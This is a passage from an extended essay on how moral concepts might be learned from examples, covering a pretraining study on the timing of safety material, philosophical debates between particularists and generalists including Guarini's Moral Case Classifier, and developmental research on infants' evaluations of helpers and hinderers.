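Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the proposal, that values should come as early as possible, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful web text rewritten to explain why it was harmful, and examples of refusing dangerous requests. Some models got this material from the start, and others only after 20% or 60% of the training. The delayed models saw only text rated as safe until then, and one other model saw only such text throughout.

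The best starting point depended on how the researchers used the model. When the versions generated text in the usual way, those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that had seen only safe text was the least safe. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, starting at 20% worked best. Some versions also learned to predict a tag that marked harmful text, so the researchers could discard any draft that seemed likely to lead to it. With this method, starting at the beginning worked best.

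An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of timing. But the amount alone can't explain the results, because the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest. Starting early didn't obviously harm general ability. Average scores were 37.2% for the earliest start and 35.6% for the latest.

The results are mixed for model raising. Training on safe text first and then on harmful topics with explanations somewhat resembles the proposed progression from simple to difficult material, and models trained this way did well in ordinary use. But the results don't support the idea that explicit lessons about harm have to begin with the first token. The results of *Alignment Pretraining* don't support it either, since stories added late worked nearly as well as stories spread throughout. Critical learning periods in image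 classifiers make it plausible that a model could become harder to change, but in these experiments its values could still be influenced in the last tenth of pretraining. Neither study tested a first-person viewpoint or compared the same moral lessons in an ordered and a shuffled sequence.

Linear probes of the models' representations separated safe text from harmful text best in the models that were trained on the safety material from the beginning, especially when it included the tag. This is partly expected, because a model that has to predict a tag for harmful text must represent whatever the tag depends on. In ordinary use, however, these models were less safe than the ones that started later.

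## Can right and wrong be learned from cases without principles?

Proposals to train a language model on good examples assume that a learner can get moral concepts from examples. Philosophers were already debating this in the 1990s, with tiny networks in mind. Some hoped that networks would show how a person could learn right from wrong without learning moral principles.

### Moral knowledge as a skill

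In 1998, the philosopher Paul Churchland described moral knowledge as a set of skills that let a competent adult recognise what is happening in a social situation and respond to it well. He holds that the brain stores these skills in the strengths of its roughly 10¹⁴ connections, much as an artificial network stores what it has learned in its weights, and that neither has to contain a list of rules.

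Churchland took as his model a network that had learned to recognise faces. Training divided the activation space of its middle layer into a region for faces and a region for everything else. Within the face region, male and female faces occupied separate parts, and each person the network knew had a small area of their own. Churchland conjectured that some layer of the human brain divides situations similarly, first into morally significant and insignificant, then into bad and praiseworthy, and then into kinds such as lying, stealing and betraying. On his account, each category has a prototype at its centre, and seeing an act as a betrayal means responding to it with a pattern of activity close to the prototype for betrayal.

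Churchland uses this picture to explain several ordinary features of moral judgment. People jump to conclusions because an incomplete scene activates the nearest prototype they have. They feel torn when a situation activates two prototypes at once, as when honesty towards a friend would mean repeating someone's hurtful remark. They rarely argue by deducing conclusions from shared premises. In a dispute about abortion, one side stresses how an embryo resembles a clump of cells and the other how it resembles a small person, each hoping to shift the opponent to a different prototype.

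On this account, moral learning takes years because it means building prototypes through many examples and repeated correction. Someone could adopt a rule in a moment, but Churchland thinks nobody acquires a moral character that way. He adds that simple skills often have to come first, and that a narrow or skewed set of examples will produce distorted categories. The warning about skewed examples fits later findings about shortcuts, such as networks that recognised cows by the grass behind them. The claim about simple skills is less certain for networks, since Rohde and Plaut's networks learned a small grammar without being trained on simpler examples first.

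In a later paper, *Rules*, Churchland objects that no living creature could pick out the relevant rules from a huge stock and apply them in real time. This is a good objection to rules that a person has to look up, but it has less force against principles built into a network's weights, because the network uses all its weights at once and doesn't need to search for the right ones.

Churchland's map of moral categories was a conjecture, and evidence from language models gives it only limited support. Probes can find moral categories in a model's activations, but these categories barely showed up when Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations without labels.

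### The argument from finite learning

Even if the brain stores moral knowledge as weights, those weights might amount to principles. Generalists hold that moral judgment depends on principles, and particularists hold that it doesn't. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, distinguishes two kinds of principle in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain kind, such as breaking a promise, is wrong overall. Under a contributory principle, the fact that an act breaks a promise always counts against it, but other considerations may outweigh that fact.

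Dancy thinks morality needs neither kind of principle, because he is a holist about reasons, meaning he thinks a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another or make no difference. Illegality is usually a reason against doing something, but it can be a reason for doing it if the aim is to protest against an intrusive law. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but Dancy doesn't think this makes the act any better.

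If reasons vary this much, it is hard to see how anyone learns to judge new cases. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with an example of how new facts change a verdict. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again.

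The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument in steps. Two worlds that are the same in every natural respect must also be the same morally. So for any right act, there is some complete natural description, N₁, such that anything fitting it is right. Another right act has the description N₂, and so on. Together these give a true statement:

if an act is N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …, then it is right

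The list may be infinite, but a person meets only finitely many acts and still applies the word "right" competently to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the items on the list must have something in common that a learner can pick up. They call a list whose items share something in this way "shaped", and they define a moral principle as a true statement linking a shaped list to rightness.

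Hewitt and Liang assigned labels to words at random, so memorising some of the labels doesn't help predict the rest. If the rightness of acts also followed no pattern, someone who had learned a thousand verdicts would still have to guess the next one.

This is a strong argument that there must be some pattern. It is a weaker argument that there must be a principle, because a network might easily learn a pattern that is far too complicated for anyone to state. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, rejects even the claim that there must be a pattern, finding no compelling reason to think that right acts have a common shape.

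### Prototypes without a common core

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts the challenge but denies that learning from instances requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can allow. He appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory. Most birds fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. People still learn the word "bird" because they pick up which properties are typical of birds and count an unusual animal as a bird if it has enough of them. Dancy suggests that people learn "right" in the same way.

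Dancy compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although neither sentence simply joins two statements. On his view, the speaker knows a range of contributions the word can make, with no core meaning behind them. Similarly, an experienced judge knows a range of differences that cruelty can make. The judge can learn from a past case that a feature might matter in a new one, but not that it must.

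The comparison with birds gives Dancy only limited support. Suppose an animal counts as a bird if it has at least three of four properties: feathers, wings, a beak and flight. A penguin has three, so it counts, while a bat has only two. No single property is essential, but the scoring rule is still a pattern, and each property always counts in the same direction. Prototypes of this kind are a good answer to the view that learning requires absolute principles, but they are compatible with contributory principles, under which a feature always counts the same way without settling the matter alone.

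Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. The rules a network follows, such as the formula that updates its weights, are not moral rules. Researchers can investigate whether anything like a moral principle forms during training.

### The Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini investigated this question in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), using a network he calls the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The case may also include any of six motives, such as self-defence or revenge, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent people. The network has to output 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it isn't.

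The classifier is a simple recurrent network like Elman's, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. It processes one phrase at a time ("Jill", then "kills", and so on), and the context units carry information forward from earlier phrases in the case. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

He tried two ways of training it. In straight training, the target output is 0 until the whole case has been presented, and only then 1 or −1. In training by partial cases, the network also has to classify the case as it unfolds. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", the target might be −1 after the first three words and change to 1 after the motive. Training by partial cases was always faster, and it allowed Guarini to train some networks that learned nothing useful from straight training. This is probably because the network can link each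 change in the verdict to the phrase that caused it, instead of relying on a single verdict at the end.

After training, each case is a point in the 24-dimensional activation space of the hidden units. Similar cases ended up close together, although the training had not specified which cases resemble each other. Guarini compares this to children, who learn to recognise moral similarities although adults rarely explain them in detail.

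To see how the points were arranged, Guarini found the 14 directions along which they varied most and drew each case as a cone, whose position, size, tilt and colours showed its 14 coordinates. The direction of greatest variation separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people each moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end.

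### The violinist

Guarini was particularly interested in an argument that Judith Jarvis Thomson made in 1971. In her example, kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist who needs to use your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this to a pregnancy caused by rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. She suggests that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end such a pregnancy. Some critics reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, while abortion is killing.

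The training set was labelled in line with the critics' view. It included four cases in which someone allows another person to die to be free of an imposed burden, all labelled permissible, and four in which someone kills for the same reason, all labelled impermissible. The network gave the matching label to all 66 test cases of these two kinds, 33 of each.

Guarini then asked which group of cases the killings most resembled inside the network. He used Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a group is spread:

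d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here x is the case, m is the average of the group, and S is a matrix that describes how much the group varies in each direction. In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one group is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and another at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 6 is 6 units from the first centre and only 4 from the second, but its Mahalanobis distance is 6/4 = 1.5 from the first group and 4/1 = 4 from the second.

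By this measure, a killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini thinks this could help explain why Thomson's argument persuades people. Someone might judge two cases differently while sensing that they are alike, then change one of the judgments when an argument draws attention to the similarity.

He explains the mismatch by arguing that killing and freedom from a burden pull in opposite directions throughout the network, but with different strengths at different stages. With invented numbers, killing might contribute −2 and freedom +3 in the hidden layer, for a total of +1. The output weights might then increase the contribution of killing to −4, which would bring the total to −1 and change the verdict.

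Two further tests support this reading. When Guarini gave the network "Jill kills Jack" with no motive or consequence, it classified the case as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with an input the network had never seen and added freedom from an imposed burden, it classified the case as permissible. The result can't be due to freedom appearing more often with one verdict, because the numbers of permissible and impermissible cases were equal.

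### A position between rules and single cases

Guarini concludes that the network is best understood through contributory standards. To compare this with the alternatives, we can write a verdict as a weighted sum:

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the act is permissible if v is positive. The positions Guarini discusses differ on whether and how a feature's weight, w, can change when other features change.

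| Position | The weight of a feature such as killing |
|---|---|
| Strong contributory standard | Has the same sign and size in every case |
| Weak contributory standard | Keeps its sign, but can change in size |
| Moderate holism (Dancy) | Has a usual sign, which other features can reverse or cancel |
| Extreme holism | Has a sign only within a particular case |
| Ultra holism | Doesn't exist, because only the whole case counts |

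Guarini defends the weak standard. He allows that planning may make a killing worse in a bank robbery but less bad in a just war, where careful planning can keep the killing within limits. He also allows conditions under which a feature stops counting, so breaking a promise may not count against someone if keeping it had become impossible. But these conditions have to be surveyable, meaning few and simple enough for people to use in their reasoning. His earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) also gives surveyable standards a central role, treating them as attempts to describe how cases can be similar.

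Ultra holism fits the network badly. Killing to escape a burden lies closer to the permissible cases than killing for money does, and there would be no reason for this if killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole. The effects of other features also seemed to add together. Along one direction, permissible cases scored high if they involved either freedom from a burden or saving many innocent people, and higher still if they involved both.

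Extreme holism, the view that nothing carries over from one combination of features to another, has trouble explaining how anyone judges new cases. If 14 motives and consequences could each be present or absent, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. A learner would need to learn a separate verdict for each one, which Guarini compares to storing them in a lookup table, while a learner with one fixed weight per feature would need to learn only 14 numbers.

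Guarini argues against Dancy's moderate holism using three versions of a story about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the entrance. In the first, they can escape only by killing him. In the second, they have to injure him gravely, and in the third, they only have to ask him to make an effort. The first version seems morally closer to the second than to the third. Guarini explains this by saying that killing still counts against the act in the first version, even if saving the others outweighs it. If saving the others cancelled the badness of killing, the first version should resemble the third.

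### What a particularist can answer

A particularist can accept everything in the cave example. Dancy's view allows that killing usually counts against an act and that it does so here, as Guarini acknowledges. The example shows that outweighing a reason differs from cancelling it, but it doesn't show that killing always counts against an act.

Guarini's argument about learning also allows for reversals. Suppose each of the 14 features has a weight, and each of the 91 pairs of features has an extra weight that applies when both are present. The learner then needs 105 weights, far fewer than the 16,384 possible combinations of features. If illegality has a weight of −2 and the pair of illegality and protest has a weight of 3, illegality lowers the total by 2 in ordinary cases but raises it by 1 in a protest. A learner can therefore generalise even if features change direction, provided the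 changes follow some pattern. This helps Dancy against Guarini, but it also supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because the 105 weights are themselves a pattern.

Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned a task with such reversals. They had to tell whether an odd number of four inputs were on, so switching on an input could change the answer either way, depending on the other three. But four inputs have only 16 combinations, and the networks had probably seen them all, so their success doesn't show that a network could judge new combinations of features whose effect has no usual direction.

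Dancy would also object to testing a feature by itself. He compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field. Guarini replies that we should remove the other contributing features but keep the background conditions that allow a feature to count. This works only if contributing features can be separated from background conditions. If a single feature can both count in favour of an act and stop killing from counting against it, removing that feature also changes the background conditions.

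Weak contributory standards also explain less of the network's behaviour than they seem to. We can know that killing counts against an act and freedom counts in its favour without knowing which outweighs the other. Dabbagh (2006), in *Moral Reasons*, calls this the combination problem and regards it as a difficulty for any generalist. The verdict of Guarini's network depends on the sizes of the contributions, which weak standards don't specify. Much of what the network has learned is therefore in its weights and not in any standard we have stated, which is close to what Churchland and Dancy had in mind.

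Particularists still have to explain how a person acquires the ability to judge. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* (2016), Nate Jackson complains that Dancy attributes a "contentless ability to discern what matters" to a good upbringing without describing the upbringing. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, Jackson suggests that by taking part in shared activities, such as raising money for families in need, children form habits that make certain features of a situation stand out. This account is at least compatible with learning in a neural network, where training can make some features affect the output more than others without anyone stating a rule.

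Guarini describes a possibility that would partly support both sides. Mathematical analysis might show that features tend strongly to count in one direction, and that nobody could learn to judge without such tendencies, but that the full list of exceptions is too long to state in words. Generalism would be right that learners need general tendencies, and particularism would be right that these can't be fully stated. He doesn't claim that this is true of people or of his network.

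### How much can 326 cases decide?

The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify simple moral cases, including new ones, without anyone giving it a principle. This modestly supports Dancy's suggestion. It is much weaker evidence about whether learning requires contributory standards, because Guarini chose the features, the cases and the verdicts. If killing counts against an act throughout the training set, a network that learns the set well will probably treat killing that way. A particularist could write a training set in which several features count for an act in some cases and against it in others, and the resulting network might have a quite different structure.

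The training method may have encouraged the same result. Training by partial cases teaches the network how the verdict changes as each phrase is added, and a contributory standard describes very nearly the same thing. Every longer case about Jack killing Jill begins with the same phrases as the bare case "Jack kills Jill", so the network may have been trained to classify the bare case on the way to the full one, although Guarini says it never trained directly on such cases. Since straight training sometimes worked, he could have checked whether the networks trained that way arranged the cases in the same way.

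The finding about similarity also depends on the choice of measure. Mahalanobis distance makes a widely spread group seem closer, so the killings might be closer to the permissible cases by this measure partly because those cases vary more. Guarini is not committed to this measure and knows of no research on which one best matches people's moral comparisons. He argues plausibly that any sensible measure would have to compare the parts of cases, but another measure could remove the mismatch his account of the violinist case is meant to explain.

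The network also has to be given its features. Guarini compares a case in which one person rapes another with a case in which one person enslaves another. The descriptions don't list a wrong that the cases share, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. A network that had never trained on cases mentioning autonomy would not detect this. Guarini suggests adding a second system to infer such features, but admits that this sketch is too simple, since how we classify a case may also affect which features we notice in it.

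Larger datasets reduce some of these problems and introduce others. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested classifiers trained on *Moral Stories*, a dataset of short written scenarios. Changing as few as three to five words, in ways that reversed the correct verdict, cut accuracy from 99.8% to as little as 51%. A classifier can therefore sort ordinary cases almost perfectly without having learned which details matter. In a somewhat similar test, Guarini's network correctly reversed its verdict when "kills" replaced "allows to die", but it had trained on examples of exactly that contrast.

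A better experiment would train networks on two sets of verdicts about the same features. In one set, each feature would always count in the same direction. In the other, some features would reverse direction when certain other features were present. The researchers would use straight training and hold back some combinations of features for testing. If networks judged the new combinations equally well in both conditions, learning would not depend on features always counting in the same direction.

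Even this might not settle the philosophical dispute. Suppose illegality has a weight of −2 and its combination with protest has a weight of 3. A particularist can say that protest turns illegality into a reason in favour of the act. A generalist can say that illegality still counts against the act, but is outweighed by a further feature in its favour, that it defies a bad law in protest. Both descriptions fit the same weights and predict the same verdicts, so choosing between them requires an argument about what a reason is.

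## Do children acquire moral concepts in this way?

Guarini's classifier learned from cases in which someone had already listed the relevant features and given the verdict. Children rarely get examples like these, yet they form moral views early. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) write in *Moral Development* that by their third birthday, children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, and they judge that hitting is wrong because it causes harm. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and an adult had permitted it.

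Nativists explain this with an evolved moral sense, which culture then elaborates. Others think children learn morality from the people around them, using the same abilities they use to learn everything else. Constructivists think children work out their moral views by making sense of their dealings with others, so these views are neither built in nor copied from parents. The positions overlap because every learner needs some built-in structure. Even a neural network starts with an architecture and a learning rule. The dispute is about whether children also start with something specifically moral.

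### The case for a built-in moral sense

In the best-known experiment, from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), 6- and 10-month-olds watched a character try and fail to climb a steep hill. A second character pushed the climber up and a third pushed the climber down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, they tended to choose the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed to be both attracted by helping and put off by hindering. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom argue that such an early preference supports the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation.

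Later studies found similar preferences when one character helped another open a box or returned a dropped ball. Hamlin's *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013) argues that infants this young have had little opportunity to learn morality, so some of the human moral sense may be built in.

Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, extend the argument to fairness. Many of the experiments they review measure how long infants look at an event, on the assumption that infants look longer at unexpected ones. Infants looked longer when somebody divided things unequally, but not when an experimenter revealed amounts that were already unequal. Infants showed no preference for a character who shared things evenly among lifeless objects. Infants as young as four months favoured a character who tried to share fairly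 and failed over one who tried to share unfairly and failed. Surian and colleagues propose that infants may have a core concept of justice, but they accept that an infant could prefer fair sharers without thinking that anyone ought to share.

### What happened when 35 centres repeated the experiment

In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at 35 centres repeated the hill experiment with a standard procedure registered in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the data from 567. Of these, 49% chose the helper, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

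With 567 infants, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with meta-analyses of earlier studies, in which 58% to 68% of infants preferred the helpful character. The pooled figures may be too high because small studies are easier to publish when they find an effect. But the meta-analyses also cover other kinds of helping, and some later studies did find a preference, including one from 2024 that used the hill again. The preference may exist under some conditions, but the original experiment is no longer good evidence that most infants have it.

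Even if a group of infants chose the helper and the hinderer equally often, every one of them could have noticed the difference. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, Soleimani, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 73 infants aged 6 or 12 months. The infants watched puppets help or hinder a cow puppet that was trying to open a box, then saw still pictures of the helper and the hinderer. A signal called the P400, which researchers associate with social perception, was stronger for the hinderer (an average of 9.43, against 7.88 for the helper, p = 0.041). A signal associated with attention didn't differ between the two.

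This is modest evidence. The researchers had predicted differences in three measures and found one. If infants responded to both characters in the same way and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of 0.05 would still be about 14%. A 2015 study also found a difference in the P400, but in the opposite direction, with a stronger response to helpers. The recordings suggest that infants may process the two characters differently, but do not show whether they see one of them as good.

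### A network with no moral core

Even a reliable preference for helpers could have a simpler cause. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, 2012) pointed out that in the original videos the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and infants may just like bouncing. Hamlin (*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, 2015) tested the bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top, and concluded that infants' preference depended on the climber's gaze. But helpers still differ in other ways. Woo (*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, 2023) notes that helpers in these studies also tend to imitate the character they help or move in time with it.

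Benton and Lapan (2021) built an explanation on this last difference. Their preprint, published as an article in 2022, describes a neural network that learns associations and has no built-in moral knowledge. In five simulations, the network reproduced the results of four studies by Hamlin's group, including the hill experiment. They propose that infants learn from everyday life that people who act in concert with others (concordant action) are more likely to interact than people who act against them (discordant action). On this account, infants who see the helper push in the direction the climber is going expect the helper to interact, so they reach for it.

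Suppose an infant's experience has linked concordant action to interaction with a strength of 0.8, and discordant action to interaction with a strength of 0.2 (these numbers are invented). While watching the show, the infant links the helper to concordant action and the hinderer to discordant action. Through these links, the helper gets a score of 0.8 for interaction and the hinderer 0.2, although the infant has never interacted with either. If experience had produced the opposite associations, the same mechanism would favour the hinderer.

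The explanation therefore depends as much on the infant's assumed experience as on the learning mechanism. Benton and Lapan assume that infants have had extensive experience of both kinds of action, in the right pattern. Recordings of infants' daily lives could test this assumption. The account also requires infants to recognise concordant action. The concordance is easy to see when two characters push the same way, but less obvious when one returns another's ball. Much of the difficulty may lie in recognising it.

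In *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025) showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character helping a target and another hindering it, then had both characters help somebody in a new situation. The infants looked longer when the former hinderer helped the original target, as if this were unexpected. When the target was a newcomer, their looking times didn't differ. If the infants had simply associated one character with helping, or judged that character to be good, they should have expected it to help the newcomer too. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants mainly infer who has a relationship with whom.

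Other infants seem to have inferred something broader. Gill and Sommerville (2023), in *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*, found that 14- to 27-month-olds who had watched a character help somebody looked longer when that character then shared unfairly than when it shared fairly. Those who had watched the character hinder somebody looked equally long at both. Helping and fair sharing don't look alike, so imitation alone can't easily explain the connection. But many of these children were old enough to have learned the connection at home.

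Benton and Lapan's simulations undermine the argument that an early preference is evidence of a built-in moral core, since a general learner can produce the same pattern. They don't show that infants learn this way, because a network built to reproduce known results can do so through a different process. The 35-centre replication also puts the preference itself in doubt. If infants don't consistently show it in the hill experiment, nativists lose their most famous evidence, and models that predict the preference may be wrong.

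The preference could also be innate without being moral. Surian and colleagues list the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke among those who attribute the findings to other kinds of core knowledge. On a view like hers, infants might be born ready to notice who engages with whom but still have to learn that helping is good.

### Distinctions that nobody teaches

Another nativist argument concerns what older children and adults know. The legal scholar John Mikhail has long compared moral knowledge to grammar, for example in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998). The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children acquire grammatical rules for which they hear too little evidence, and concluded that part of this knowledge must be innate. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

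The moral version of this argument often uses runaway trains. Most people think a bystander may divert a train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Most also think the bystander may not push a large man in front of the train to stop it, although one person dies and five survive in both cases. A common explanation is that people judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm that is only a side effect. To apply this distinction, they have to work out what the bystander is trying to do and which events are means to it. Parents hardly ever explain the distinction. If children draw it anyway, and could learn it only from evidence they never get, their ability to draw it must be partly innate.

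In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail replies to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who had criticised moral nativism. Mikhail argues that Sripada's objection works only if children have to learn simple commands such as "share your toys". Mikhail thinks even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency.

The argument depends on its claim about what evidence a learner would need, which is difficult to establish without trying different learners. Language models offer a partial test. Probes trained on some kinds of moral contrast in OLMo-2 1B worked on quite different kinds, so a general learning rule can pick up moral distinctions that go beyond single words. But the text that models learn from includes adults' explanations of their moral judgments, and probably discussions of moral dilemmas about runaway trains. The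 models' success is therefore weak evidence about what a three-year-old could learn from being told not to hit.

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, raises a problem for explanations that rely on innate modules. Before children can use a built-in grammar, they have to pick out speech from other sounds, divide it into units and guess what speakers intend, all without much instruction. If general learning can teach them these skills from such limited evidence, it may be able to teach them grammar too. The same reasoning applies to morality, since a built-in rule against using people as means would be useless to a child who hadn't yet learned to recognise what people are trying to do.

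### Inferring a rule from a few examples

*Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) describes moral learning, a field that studies how general processes such as Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning contribute to moral beliefs. Bayesian inference starts with several hypotheses and raises the probability of those that make the evidence more likely. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols uses Bayesian inference to explain how children could learn subtle moral rules from few examples.

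Suppose a child considers two rules. The narrow one forbids causing harm and covers 10 kinds of behaviour. The wide one also forbids letting harm happen and covers 20. The child sees adults condemn five people, all of whom caused harm. If the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. Every example therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule:

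odds after five examples = 2⁵ = 32 to 1

If the child began by thinking the rules equally likely, the narrow one now has a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. Without being told, the child can infer that letting harm happen is different, because adults would probably have condemned it by now if the rule covered it.

When the one-unit story network trained only on thefts, it learned nothing from the absence of loans. Gradient descent on a handful of examples doesn't treat missing cases as evidence the way Nichols's learner does. A large network might acquire something like this ability after training on many related tasks, but that would take far more than five examples.

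Nichols's account is a good reply to the claim that children couldn't learn such distinctions without much instruction, but it has two weak points. First, the child must already be able to formulate both rules, and a nativist can ask where the concepts of causing and allowing came from. Second, the examples must be roughly representative. If adults condemn active harm more often only because it is easier to notice, the child will become confident in a rule that is too narrow.

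The account also fits poorly with Dancy's suggestion that people learn right and wrong without principles, because on this account the child infers a rule. It is still compatible with learning from cases, since the child is given only cases.

### Learning by imagining what would happen

Railton agrees that general learning is enough but gives a larger role to imagination and feeling. On his account, people continually build models of how the world works and how good or bad things are for those involved. They use these models to predict what will happen and revise them when the predictions are wrong.

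Railton's main comparison is with rats in a maze. A rat forms a map that doesn't depend on where it is standing. At an important junction, activity in the map runs ahead along each possible path before the rat moves. When the rat rests, the activity covers routes it has rarely taken and even starts to construct short cuts it has never used. Railton thinks people can build similar maps of the social world, which represent what an act would mean for anyone affected, not just for themselves. In his account, empathy supplies the values by letting people simulate how somebody else would feel.

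This would explain how a child could object to something that everyone nearby accepts. Being able to imagine being the victim gives the child a reason to object, which a child who only copied other people's verdicts would not have. Surian and colleagues tell an anecdote about a girl who complained that her kindergarten teacher had favourites. When her father asked why the teacher shouldn't have favourites, since the teacher was in charge, she answered that the other children would feel bad.

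Even recognising help may require simulation. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that whether somebody helped depends partly on what would have happened without them. Pushing a climber who was about to reach the top anyway makes no difference, although it looks the same as a push the climber needed.

Railton's evidence is strongest for navigation and weaker for morality. He relies partly on infant research to argue that people represent the value of others' actions from no particular point of view, and he wrote before the large replication. Like a child, a language model learns by correcting its predictions, and predicting a story well may require some model of what the characters want. The main difference is that the model predicts words, while the child also predicts what will happen to itself and other people.

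### How a child's experience differs from a training set

The most obvious difference is that children learn from far less language. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 22 million by the third birthday, when children already make and justify moral judgments. OLMo-2 1B had trained on about 2 billion tokens when probes could first distinguish moral words from neutral ones, and on about 10 billion when they could first detect differences in moral context. A token is often shorter than a word, and the 2 billion figure depends partly on when Ai2 saved its checkpoints, but the gap is still very large. It suggests that children either start with more structure than a language model or learn more from each experience.

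Children learn from more than words. Dahl and Srinivasan report that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and that most children sometimes try to comfort people in distress by their second birthday. Other people's suffering therefore affects children before they have any concept of wrongdoing. This response could be a built-in starting point for moral learning without being a moral concept. In pretraining, a model's only feedback is how well it predicted the next token, and a description of someone crying gets no more weight than a description of the weather.

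Children also produce many of their own examples. Around their first birthday, they help and hit other people increasingly often, and their families respond with strong encouragement or disapproval. A child who takes a toy can see the other child's reaction, give the toy back and see what changes. This resembles an experiment, which is a better way to learn about causes than watching events that tend to occur together. A model in pretraining doesn't control which text comes next. Reinforcement learning is more similar because the model's actions have consequences, but it usually comes after the model has learned most of its concepts from text. Children's control over their experience may also help them find a useful order for their examples, and people seem to benefit more from such an order than standard networks do.

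Children usually love the people who correct them. Govrin (2014), in *The ABC of moral development*, even traces moral judgment to the child's early attachments. *The moral brain in early childhood and the role parents play* describes a study in which parents' beliefs about justice were related to how their young children's brains responded to violations of moral norms. Those responses predicted whether the children would intervene at a cost to themselves. The article presents the link between parents and children as the parents' influence, but it could also reflect genes, neighbourhoods and other things they share.

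Affection might make a correction more memorable or give the child a reason to care about it. But it can't be the only source of moral views, because preschoolers say that hitting is wrong even when an adult permits it. This means they aren't merely obeying adults, though they could still be learning from examples. A learner could reach the same conclusion if harm predicted disapproval better than rule-breaking did in the examples it saw.

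Dahl and Srinivasan describe how, after the preschool years, children become more willing to make exceptions, for example by accepting that unequal shares are sometimes fair. This looks a little like progressive differentiation, in which a broad distinction comes first and finer ones later. But children also acquire new knowledge and learn to weigh competing concerns, and either could produce the same sequence.

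### Do moral categories in a network match the brain?

If children and networks learned in similar ways, we might expect similar representations. In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) looked for this similarity in vision. They further trained AlexNet, an object-recognition network, on photographs that people had assigned to ten moral categories, which were the positive and negative sides of five moral foundations, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. The network chose the right category for 27.4% of 589 new images. A classifier that used only the original AlexNet's guesses about which objects were present was right for 23.6%, a difference of about 22 images.

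The researchers then scanned 30 people as they judged 120 of the photographs. From activity in the visual cortex, they predicted the activations in MoralNet's final layer. The predicted and actual activations correlated at 0.193 on average, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Noise in the brain scans limits how high the correlation can be, and the researchers estimated that 0.193 was about 80% of that limit. The correlation was highest for cheating (0.247) and lowest for authority (0.08).

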